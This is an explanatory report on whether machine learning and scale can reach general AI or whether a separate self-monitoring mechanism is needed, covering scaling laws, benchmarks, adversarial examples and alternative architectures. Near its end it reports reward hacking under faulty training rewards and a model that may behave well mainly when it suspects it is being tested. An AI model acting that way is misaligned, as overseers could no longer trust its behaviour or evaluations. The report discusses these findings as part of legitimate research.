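# Whether machine learning alone can reach general AI, or whether it needs a separate mechanism for reasoning about its own behaviour

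## What is meant by learning alone, general AI and reasoning about one's own behaviour

General AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a computer system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Most of the systems that researchers now compare with that standard are built with machine learning, in which a program acquires an ability by adjusting itself to data or rewards, without anyone writing down the rules. Some researchers hold that better learning systems, with more data and computation, will reach general AI. Others hold that such systems have no proper means of examining their own behaviour and that engineers will have to build one. They point out that a deliberate opponent can still easily make a trained system fail. Optimists reply that preventing such manipulation is a hard engineering problem that will eventually be solved.

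Part of the disagreement is about words. People on both sides use "alone" and "general" in several senses, and a claim can be plausible in one sense but false in another.

### How a language model is made

The debate centres on language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text and then, in further training, to follow instructions, reason and act. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose results depend on a very large set of adjustable numbers, the weights. Developers start with random weights and an enormous body of text, which they cut into short pieces (tokens). At each position the network gives a probability to every possible next token. The training program then computes a penalty, the loss, equal to −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave the token that came next. The loss is about 1.39 when p is 0.25 and falls to about 0.69 when p is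 0.5. The program works out which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, moves the weight slightly that way, and repeats. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, from the time of GPT-4, Legg, a co-founder of the laboratory Google DeepMind, spoke of this process running over trillions of tokens.

Training on prediction alone produces a system that continues text. Developers next train it on examples of good responses, and then use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, on tasks with checkable answers. The model makes a batch of attempts at a mathematics problem or a piece of software, and a checking program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25. In one common scheme, each correct attempt then counts as 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and each wrong one as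 0 − 0.25 = −0.25, and training makes attempts with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely. Developers do not have to write rules for checking a sum twice or giving up on a failing approach, because training reinforces such habits if they raise the share of right answers.

Once a model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed. What changes is the context window, the text the model can draw on while it works. Legg pointed out that a model can use a fact in its context immediately and can absorb patterns into its weights slowly during training, but has nothing like the human ability to hear a name today and recall it tomorrow. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), still describes many current systems as learning only in training or in context. So if a model in use detects its own mistake, the discovery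 can change what it does next only through the text in its context window or through an outside program that stores the discovery and acts on it.

### Three senses of "alone"

In this report, the claim that machine learning alone suffices means that a system can reach general AI through abilities it acquires in training, without a hand-designed reasoning component. Engineers still choose the layout of the network, the data and the rewards, which leaves open where the learned part stops.

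In the narrowest sense, learning "alone" means the bare network answering immediately. Legg compared sampling from a GPT-4-era model in this way to blurting out the first thing that comes to mind. A broader sense includes the network reasoning at length, writing out intermediate steps, trying alternatives and reviewing its work with strategies it learned in training. The broadest sense also includes hand-written software around the network, such as a search procedure, a monitor that can block an output, or a proof checker that verifies each step of a formal proof. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo was a system of this kind. Legg's example of machine creativity was AlphaGo's move 37, which he said came from a search that found merit in a move the program had rated as unlikely.

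The answer to the main question can depend on how its terms are read. A network that gets a certain kind of proof right in 2% of its drafts would be nearly useless on its own. But if a hand-written program requests fifty drafts, runs each through a proof checker and returns any that pass, the chance of at least one correct proof is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, assuming the drafts succeed or fail independently. Those who think learning is enough will credit the network because it wrote the proof, while those who think a separate mechanism is needed will credit the checker because it caught the errors and people built it. If further training taught the same network to find the flaws in its own drafts without a checker, the case for learning alone would be much stronger, but only on the reading that allows the network to reason at length.

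Researchers disagree on which boundary to draw. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools, because developers often keep the inner workings secret and the parts may not be separable. They concede that this makes a model's measured intelligence depend on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) lean towards the opposite view in *A Definition of AGI*, describing very long contexts and external search as "capability contortions", workarounds that hide a missing memory and give a brittle illusion of generality.

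Legg's position falls between these. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), a podcast interview, he saw no fundamental blockers, but said that continual learning might require a store for new information and a process that later trains the model on its contents. This would be a change to the architecture, which more data won't provide. It would not be a hand-designed reasoning component, so it is compatible with learning alone as defined above, though not under a stricter definition that allows only the network itself.

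### What counts as reasoning about one's own behaviour

Psychologists use the term metacognition for monitoring one's own thinking and using what one notices to control it. Burnell and colleagues divide it into three parts. A student sitting an exam, for example, knows that dates are a weak spot (metacognitive knowledge), feels that the answer to question six was a guess (monitoring), and goes back to it in the remaining ten minutes (control). For an AI system, metacognition covers knowing its limits, accurately estimating how likely it is to be right, noticing errors, judging where a piece of information came from, and changing strategy when something has gone wrong.

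The idea that general AI should have this ability is older than language models. Burnell and colleagues quote an early definition, from a 2007 book edited by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, under which general AI includes "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control". Few people on either side would object to that. They disagree about whether training can produce the ability inside the same network that does the rest of the work, or whether it needs a separate component that monitors the network from outside. Tests of the kind that Burnell and colleagues propose can't settle this, because they are designed to measure what a system accomplishes, not how, and a system of either kind could pass.

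### Definitions of general AI

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He argues that high skill at a fixed task is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. On his definition, a fair measure has to account for the system's built-in knowledge, how much experience it needed, including training data, and how much the new tasks differ from the old ones.

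"Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) defines several levels of general AI instead of a single threshold. A "Competent" general AI performs at or above the median of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. An "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile and an "Exceptional" one the 99th. Hendrycks and colleagues set the standard at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They measure this across ten abilities drawn from human intelligence testing, each worth ten points, and treat a score of 100 as general AI.

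Legg defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. He proposes testing for it in two stages. First, the system must match typical human performance on every task in a large battery. Then a team with full access to the system's internals gets a month or two to look for any other cognitive task that people can typically do but the system can't, and the system fails if the team finds one.

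| Definition | Is metacognition required? | Is resistance to manipulation required? |
|---|---|---|
| Chollet | Not by name | No; the test is novelty, with no opponent |
| Morris and colleagues | Yes, as a "key prerequisite" | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No; avoiding invented facts comes nearest | No |
| Burnell and colleagues | Yes, as one of ten faculties | No; judging the source of information comes nearest |
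| Legg, speaking to Google DeepMind | As far as typical people have it | As far as typical people have it |

The entries in the middle column are uncertain, partly because researchers use "metacognition" differently. Morris and colleagues count the ability to learn new tasks as metacognitive, along with knowing when to ask for help. By their usage, Chollet's definition requires metacognition and little else. Burnell and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the "Levels" paper, list learning as a separate faculty, and by their usage Chollet's definition does not address metacognition. Morris and colleagues also leave open whether a system must pass the metacognitive tasks to earn a given level. They expect each level to require passing a very high share of all tasks, but probably not 100%.

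Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of general AI gives 4 points out of 100 for avoiding invented facts. In 2025, GPT-5 scored none of those 4 points and 57 overall, though newer models have since replaced it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares rival definitions, finds one clear advantage in this one. Psychologists had already fixed its ten areas, so nobody can raise a system's score by quietly dropping the areas where it is weak. The paper also criticises the definition for not stating whether performance in response to prompts is enough, which is another form of the problem of what "alone" means.

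None of the five makes resistance to a hostile opponent a separate requirement. Legg's comes closest, because people look for failures in his second stage, but they look for abilities the system lacks, whereas a manipulator looks for an input that disrupts an ability it normally has. Still, a system that mislabels a picture any ordinary person would label correctly has failed at something people can typically do, and on a plain reading of Legg's rule that should count. The rule doesn't require perfection, because people can be manipulated too. MIT Technology Review's *Human brains can be hacked like computers with adversarial examples* (2018) described photographs that researchers had altered to mislead human viewers.

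### Average case and worst case

Average-case performance is how often a system succeeds on inputs drawn at random from its normal environment. Worst-case performance is how well it does on the permitted input it handles worst. A system can have excellent average-case performance and still do very badly in the worst case.

Suppose a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, errs on 0.1% of random inputs. It makes about 1,000 mistakes in a million inputs, which is excellent for many purposes. But an opponent who chooses the input needs only one mistake, and one who already knows of a mistake needs only a single try. Finding one may not take skill, since the opponent can submit random inputs. The chance of at least one error in n tries is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which passes 50% at 693 tries and 99% at 4,603. If the error rate were a tenth as high, the opponent would need about ten times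 as many tries, which may not be much of an obstacle if the attack is automated.

Often the opponent can only make a small change to an ordinary input. The location of the errors then matters as much as their number. Suppose the million inputs are numbered from 1 to 1,000,000 and the classifier errs on every number that ends in 500. That makes 1,000 errors, or 0.1%, and every input is within 500 steps of one of them, so an opponent who can shift an input by up to 500 steps can make the classifier fail every time. If the same 1,000 errors instead fill the block from 1 to 1,000, the opponent can succeed only from inputs 1 to 1,500, which is 0.15% of the total. The two classifiers would still get the same score on an ordinary accuracy test.

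The ordinary error rate is the probability that f(x) is wrong for a random input x. The error rate under attack is the probability that f(x′) is wrong for at least one x′ within a distance ε of x. For deep networks, which are neural networks with many layers, the error rate under attack can be far higher than the ordinary one. MIT Technology Review's *How we might protect ourselves from malicious AI* (2019) reproduces a classic demonstration in which a network labels a photograph of a panda a gibbon after a faint pattern of noise is added.

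One explanation is that networks rely on fine detail that people overlook. The researcher Andrew Ilyas argued in Communications of the ACM that these subtle features do help to identify the object, but are easy to subvert. On this account, relying on them explains both why the network performs well on average and why it performs badly in the worst case. The pattern also appears outside the laboratory. MIT Technology Review's *A turtle and a rifle* called Tesla's software "normally brilliant" at following the lines on a road, and described an attack in which slight changes to the markings led it into the oncoming lane.

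### How the two disputes became joined

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues drew attention to adversarial inputs, which an opponent chooses to make a system fail. Researchers could study them as a security problem without taking any view on general AI, and in May 2019 MIT Technology Review still presented them that way, as a weakness that new research might reduce.

In October 2019 *Nature* published a feature by Douglas Heaven, *Why deep-learning AIs are so easy to fool*. It opened with an imagined accident in which a few stickers on a stop sign make a self-driving car misread it as a speed limit sign. Chollet, then at Google, told *Nature* that the basic brittleness of deep networks has no fix. According to the feature, he and others thought researchers would have to add further abilities to the pattern-matching network. The following month, Chollet again wrote at the start of *On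 the Measure of Intelligence* that AI systems were brittle, needed a lot of data, and could not handle situations that differed slightly from their training.

The argument draws a general conclusion from worst-case failures. It holds that because an opponent can make the network fail on an input that no person would get wrong, the network never had the concept its average score suggested, and more training of the same kind won't supply it. Each step is open to challenge. A system may have an ability that an opponent can disrupt, as the altered photographs suggest of human vision. And the failure of today's training doesn't show that every kind of training would fail. The remedies in the *Nature* feature were also broader than a separate mechanism for reasoning about one's own behaviour. They included systems that explore the world for themselves, write their own code and retain memories,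 and any of these might come from a better learning system without a separate component to monitor it.

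## The case that learning and scale are enough

People who think learning is enough argue that a language model's prediction error falls predictably as developers add resources, and that the model's abilities grow as the error falls. They add that more general methods have eventually beaten programs in which engineers built human knowledge by hand. They therefore expect a system to learn to monitor its own behaviour as well, wherever its training rewards that.

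Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the many methods of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from something much simpler, training a predictor on a very large body of data. Pachocki also calls the predictor a compressor, because prediction and compression are equivalent. A program that gives the next token a probability of p can store that token in −log₂ p bits, so a token with a probability of 0.25 takes 2 bits and one with a probability of 0.5 takes 1. To compress a text further, the program has to use more of the regularities behind it. A network might memorise that 42 follows "6 × 7 =", but there are far too many longer multiplications to memorise, so it can predict their answers reliably only by multiplying.

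### Prediction error and resources

The best-known formula for how the loss falls comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who published it in 2022 in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the average loss per token on text the model has not seen. N is the number of weights in the network, and D is the number of tokens it was trained on. E is the loss that would remain even with an unlimited network and unlimited data, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The second term is the loss added by having a finite network, and the third is the loss added by having finite data. Researchers find the constants A, B, a and b by training many models of different sizes and fitting the curve to the results.

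With round constants close to the published ones (E = 1.7, A = 400, B = 400, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28), the formula gives a loss of 1.7 + 0.159 + 0.333 = 2.192 for a network with 10 billion weights and 100 billion training tokens. With ten times as many of both, the loss is 1.947, and with ten times as many again it is 1.825. Computation grows roughly with N × D, so each step takes about a hundred times as much computation as the one before, yet the first lowers the loss by 0.245 and the second by only 0.122. The typical probability that the model gives to the correct token, e^(−L), rises from about 11% to 14% and then 16%. Under this formula it can never pass about 18%, because the loss cannot fall below E.

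The formula predicts steady progress, but each further gain requires far more data and computing power than the last. The constants are also less certain than they first seemed. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed part of Hoffmann and colleagues' data and refitted the curve, which gave a higher floor, about 1.8, and faster improvement from extra data. The two fits give similar predictions for models of the size Hoffmann and colleagues trained, but diverge for the much larger models that matter here.

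In November 2026 OpenAI published a chart of the losses of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, about seven times faster. Many readers of the chart drew the conclusion that the machine learning researcher Raschka (2026) used as the title of a post, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*.

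The chart is good evidence that prediction keeps improving, but much weaker evidence for the formula, because it plots loss against date rather than against N, D or computation. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training computation. A fixed method with steadily growing resources would also not be expected to produce a sudden acceleration, so either the resources jumped or the method changed. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape may be partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but allows that it is possible, because OpenAI admits that it held out only a small amount of data.

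Losses from different companies' models are even harder to compare. Suppose two models both give a word a probability of 0.25. A model that treats the word as one token has a loss of 1.39 per token, while one that splits it into two tokens averages 0.69, although neither predicts the word better. Davidmanheim (2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*) points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes their loss per token look lower.

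### From lower error to new abilities

The second step is that models gain abilities as they get better at prediction. This is generally true, but knowing a model's loss in advance isn't enough to determine which abilities will appear.

A model could become competent at arithmetic with little change in its overall loss, partly because the loss is an average over every token and an important ability may affect very few of them. Suppose that one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum, and that the probability the model gives the right answer rises from 0.01 to 0.9. The loss on that token falls from 4.61 to 0.11, but the average over the thousand tokens falls by only 0.0045.

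Long tasks can also make gradual improvement at each step look sudden to someone who counts only finished tasks. If a task takes fifty steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes about 0.5% of its attempts (0.9⁵⁰). At 99% per step, it finishes about 61%.

Even people who favour the loss as a measure accept that it doesn't predict which capabilities will appear. Davidmanheim quotes Pachocki as expecting "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale, without knowing what they will be. OpenAI's best internal model was at 0.732 in November 2026. At the pace Cotra and colleagues measured, reaching 0.70 would take about two and a half months. In a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, replied that nobody had predicted which capabilities would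 appear at which loss.

Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, is also just one part of what makes a model capable. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this point in reply to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called the pretraining loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but noted that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes next. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article, gives figures for four OpenAI models. The capability index in the table is Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

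| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 and o3 to reason at length, and they are far more capable than GPT-4o although they predict text almost equally well. GPT-4.5 predicts text best of the four but is only the third most capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, but their scores on the index rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

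These figures count against the simplest version of the argument, that a lower loss is all a developer needs. They are much weaker evidence against the view that learning is enough, since reinforcement learning is learning too. They also fit badly with Pachocki's claim that the other methods mostly harness what the predictor already has, unless GPT-4o had a great deal of ability that nobody had yet harnessed. It may well have, in which case the loss measures a potential that developers still have to find ways of using.

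### The benchmark record

AI models have improved very quickly on tests, whatever the mechanism. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. The best model solved about 5% of Tier 4 when it appeared in July 2025. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026 and solved the last remaining problem that no earlier AI had solved. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores can no longer distinguish the best models from one another.

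*Humanity's Last Exam* covers expert questions from many disciplines. Phan and colleagues, who introduced it in January 2025, reported a best score of 8% on the full set. By November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 74.2%, according to Anthropic's announcement of the model. Fable 5.2 could use tools, so part of the gain may come from the software around the network, which would not count as machine learning "alone" in the narrowest sense.

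Older tests became saturated in the same way. The newsletter Understanding AI reports scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing earns 25%. GPT-2 scored 32.4%, GPT-3 43.9% and GPT-4 86.4%, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. Scores then stopped rising because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. Scores that level off near the top of a benchmark may therefore show only that the test can no longer measure improvement.

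This record, along with the famous mathematical problems that AI solved in 2026, makes it hard to argue that trained systems are close to their limits. But nearly all of the record comes from questions whose answers people can check, which are also the questions on which reinforcement learning works best. A model can score 97.6% on FrontierMath without giving any sign of which answers it was unsure about. The record therefore supports the second step of the argument much better than the fourth.

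Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts a turning point in April 2024, after which the best score on Epoch's own capability index grew almost twice as fast as before. This was roughly when reasoning models appeared and the leading companies turned to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's chart as showing that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely after pretraining. Progress sped up when developers found another way to train models, which is not quite what we would expect if progress depended only on making them bigger.

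### Better algorithms or more computation

According to 机器之心, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, so a model's strength can now be judged much better from its loss than from the computation used to train it. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations each, and many with far fewer. Some of these models advanced the frontier. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that figure in a single run.

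Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years, one thirty-sixth as many.

Progress in algorithms also depends on computation, however, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the pace of software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × computation^0.45, where the labour can be human or AI. In this model, doubling the computation for experiments while labour stays the same makes progress about 37% faster. Quadrupling labour without adding computation makes it only about 2.1 times as fast, because the extra researchers have to wait for machines. Many algorithmic improvements also help only in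 large training runs, and may do nothing for a small model or even make it worse, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* Kaplan accepts that computation is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research. It increasingly goes into experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

Strictly, scaling means adding parameters, data or computation while keeping the same basic method. If Kaplan is right, scaling in this sense has not been the main source of recent progress, and "scale is enough" poorly describes how the best models came about. The claim that learning is enough is stronger, because the advances that Kaplan's figures cover are better ways of training a network, and none of the gains in the table above came from engineers writing rules for how the network should reason.

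The claim that learning is enough has content only if some possible discovery would count against it, and none could if every invention is called "learning" once it works. The obvious candidate is a hand-designed component that reasons or monitors and that training can't replace. The last few advances were of another kind, but that doesn't rule out such a discovery.

### What the holders expect

The leaders of the large laboratories rarely say that scale alone will produce general AI. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, is near the middle of the debate. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes an interview in which he said that existing techniques might scale up to general AI "with some innovation", and put the chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing at roughly 50%. The Free Press Journal reported in October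 2026 that he nevertheless expects general AI within two to three years. These views are compatible if a well-funded laboratory can find any missing ideas in that time.

On 25 November 2026, Shane Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to a report on Digg. Minimal AGI means a system that can match what people can typically do. The forecast doesn't depend on current methods being sufficient, since Legg has said elsewhere that continual learning may need a change of architecture. In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, most respondents doubted that scaling current approaches would lead to general AI.

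According to readers discussing Scott Alexander's essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, one of its main points is that the laboratories are content to scale for as long as scaling works, but could all turn to the search for a new paradigm if it stopped working. On that reading, a missing idea would delay general AI by less than the sceptics hope. This is a good reply to anyone who takes comfort in the limits of language models, but it only addresses how long general AI will take. It leaves open the possibility that a new paradigm is necessary, and it would hold just as well if that paradigm were a separate mechanism for self-monitoring.

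### The bitter lesson

People who expect any missing idea to be another learning method rely heavily on Rich Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into their programs, and that this helps at first, but general methods that use growing computation later overtake those programs by a wide margin.

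Sutton gave four main cases. In chess, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how strong players think. The same happened in Go about twenty years later, through search and learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and deep learning then extended the lead. In computer vision, networks that learned their own features did far better than earlier programs written to look for edges and other features chosen by hand.

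*Transformer* describes how researchers in the 1970s built a program to diagnose bacterial infections by interviewing doctors and turning their answers into hundreds of if-then rules. Anything the doctors knew but couldn't put into words was left out of the program. A learned system does not need anyone to be able to explain the skill. DeepMind's AlphaZero later beat Stockfish, a leading chess program, without training on human games.

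Not all of these cases support learning alone. Sutton named search as well as learning as a method that keeps improving with computation. Deep Blue won at chess in 1997 mainly by search, with a hand-built method for judging positions. AlphaZero learned how to judge positions, but people wrote the procedure that explores possible moves and their consequences. Both programs support the case for general methods over imitations of human expertise, but they relied on hand-written search to look ahead before acting.

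Sutton advised researchers to build in only general methods that let a system make its own discoveries, and not what people have already discovered about the world. A hand-written list of rules about which of its answers a model should distrust would clearly go against this advice, but a general procedure for examining any line of reasoning might not, if it improved with more computation as search does. The history is therefore a good reason to doubt that detailed, hand-designed self-monitoring will succeed, but it is weaker evidence against a simple outer loop around a learned network.

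### Whether training rewards self-monitoring

All four of Sutton's fields had a clear score, which self-monitoring often lacks. A chess program wins or loses, and a speech recogniser gets the word right or wrong. The last step of the argument is the weakest point in the case. Learning improves whatever raises the score, so that step holds only where a system earns more reward by monitoring its own behaviour.

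Training sometimes clearly rewards a model for checking its own work. Suppose a model solves 70 out of 100 problems on its first attempt. If it rereads its work, notices 24 of its 30 mistakes and corrects half of those, it solves 82, as long as it doesn't spoil any right answers. Reinforcement learning will favour the rereading even though nobody designed it. Pretraining also rewards a kind of self-assessment. If a token comes next 60% of the time, a model that gives it a probability of 0.6 has an average loss of 0.67, counting all the alternatives as one, while an overconfident model that gives it 0.9 has an average loss of 0.98. But this teaches the model how uncertain the text is, not how likely its own answer is to be true.

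Other rewards encourage guessing. Under the common scheme of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a guess with a 20% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.2, while admitting ignorance earns nothing, so training always favours the guess. Developers can instead score a wrong answer as −1 and keep 0 for admitting ignorance. If p is the chance of being right, the expected reward for answering is then p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is positive only when p is above one half. To do well under this scheme, the model has to judge its own chance of being right. This is still learning alone as defined here, because engineers choose the rewards in any case, but it requires them to think of using this reward and to have a checker that has the right answer.

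When the checker is faulty, training can reward behaviour that a self-monitor ought to stop, because a model that notices it is exploiting a faulty test and stops would earn less reward than one that carries on. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic rewards. According to 机器之心, Kaplan warned that under intensive training, a flaw in even one reward can amplify misaligned behaviour and a tendency to pursue the score for its own sake. Some of the misbehaviour that Anthropic recently disclosed was connected with damaged environments of this kind.

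Kaplan proposes relying more on the predictor and less on intensive reinforcement learning. Anthropic gave four models the same later stages of training, then scored their misaligned behaviour in an automated audit, where lower is better. The score fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Claude Haiku 5.5, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan takes this as preliminary evidence that stronger pretrained models generalise better from training in good behaviour. If so, scale might produce some self-control that was not directly rewarded.

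Kaplan acknowledges that in the same audit, Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it might be under test, so its better score may partly reflect good behaviour under observation. Pachocki expects such awareness to increase as the loss falls. The model would then have learned to take account of its own situation without a hand-designed mechanism, much as the argument predicts. But developers would also find it harder to tell whether the model controls itself when it believes nobody is checking.

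## The case for a different kind of learning or for adding symbolic reasoning

Some of the best-known critics of scaling are as committed to machine learning as the people they criticise. According to Fortune (2025), Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in early 2025 that scaling up language models alone would not produce human-level AI. He wants machines to learn from something other than text, and in a different way. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agrees that scaling is not enough, but wants engineers to combine networks with explicit rules and logic. People often quote the two together, but only Marcus denies that learning alone can reach general AI.

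The most quoted survey on the subject doesn't separate these positions. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield general AI, and 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". LeCun and Marcus could both give that answer, and so could someone who thinks general AI needs a better form of reinforcement learning. The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research.

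The AAAI survey also asked what minimum share of symbolic techniques, which manipulate explicit symbols by fixed rules, human-level reasoning would require. Of those who answered, 61.8% said half or more. But only slightly over 55% of respondents answered the questions on reasoning, so this majority was about 160 people, or a third of the whole sample. Most of them did research related to reasoning. The survey also predates the 2026 results that bear most directly on the question.

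### Predicting an abstract representation

LeCun's main objection is that predicting every detail of the world wastes effort on details that nobody can predict. Suppose a camera films a ball rolling past a tree. In each frame, leaves in the wind randomly turn 5,000 pixels black (0) or white (1), and the ball covers 25 pixels. The best guess for a leaf pixel is 0.5, which has a squared error of 0.25, so the leaves add 1,250 to the total error however good the model is. Putting the ball in entirely the wrong place adds only 50, or 4% as much, because the model gets 25 pixels wrong where it expected the ball and 25 where the ball actually was.

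LeCun (2022) proposed an alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), in a position paper called *A path towards autonomous machine intelligence*. It works as follows:

1. An encoder, a network that condenses its input into a list of numbers, turns the current frame x into a representation s_x.
2. Another encoder turns a later frame y into a representation s_y.
3. A predictor network estimates s_y from s_x, and may also take account of an action a that the system performed in between.
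4. Training adjusts the networks to reduce the distance between the estimate and s_y.

The error to reduce is ‖P(s_x, a) − s_y‖², where P is the predictor. If the representation holds only the ball's position and speed, the leaves add nothing to this error. The encoders can omit the leaves because the system never has to redraw the frame.

The encoders could also leave out all the other information in the frames. If both output only zeros for every frame, the error would be zero, but the representations would contain no information about the frames. Researchers call this collapse. One way to prevent it is to add a penalty when different frames get representations that are too similar.

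The objection is stronger for video than for text. Text also has unpredictable detail, represented by E in the formula for a language model's loss, but writers have already left out most of what a camera would record, such as individual leaves. Language models have therefore progressed much further than an argument about pixels would suggest.

LeCun would use the learned predictor as a world model in a system of six modules. A perception module estimates the current state of the world. An actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the resulting states, and a cost module scores those states. A short-term memory holds the states. The system compares many sequences and carries out the one with the lowest predicted cost. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, the sixth module, the configurator, sets up the others for each task,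 possibly by adjusting their parameters. For a driver looking for a parking space, it might tune perception to gaps between cars.

The configurator is the part of the design most like a separate mechanism for controlling the system's own behaviour. But LeCun assumes that all six modules are differentiable, meaning that a training program can work out how a small change in each would affect the cost. Training could then shape the configurator along with the other modules. LeCun leaves open how the configurator would learn to break a complex task into smaller ones, which may be the hardest part. The search through possible actions is also designed rather than learned, as in AlphaZero, so on the strictest reading neither system relies on learning alone.

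So far the evidence for the design comes mostly from video and robotics. Assran and colleagues at Meta trained *V-JEPA 2* (2025) on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms could then use the model to plan how to pick up objects and put them down in two laboratories that had supplied none of the recordings. This is an impressive result from so little robot data, but it is a long way from general AI. LeCun has since left Meta for a new company, AMI Labs, which builds systems that plan in this way.

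### Learning that does not stop

Rich Sutton doesn't think language models are the way to general AI, although supporters of scaling like to quote his essay *The Bitter Lesson*. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Sutton and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, argue that a system can't get far beyond what people know by imitating them. They want agents that learn from their own actions over months or years, with rewards based on the results. A health assistant, for example, might learn from a user's resting heart rate instead of a rater's opinion of its advice.

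Such an agent would have to keep changing its weights without losing what it had already learned. A network with two weights shows why this is difficult. Suppose its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and that with both weights at 1 it correctly outputs 2 for the input (1, 1). It is then trained only on a new example, in which the input (1, 0) should give 3. This changes only w₁, because x₂ is 0, and raises it to 3. The network now outputs 4 for (1, 1), which is wrong. Weights of 3 and −1 would fit both examples, but training finds them only if it uses the old example along with the new one.

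Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Developers can avoid it by mixing old data with new, which is manageable for an occasional large training run but much harder for a system that has to learn every day. Shane Legg's proposed store for new information is one way to avoid the problem.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, has a broader complaint, that models generalise much worse than people. A model that fixes one bug may introduce a second, then bring back the first when a user points out the second. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever gave this poor generalisation as the reason the field was returning to an "age of research", this time with very large computers, after an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025.

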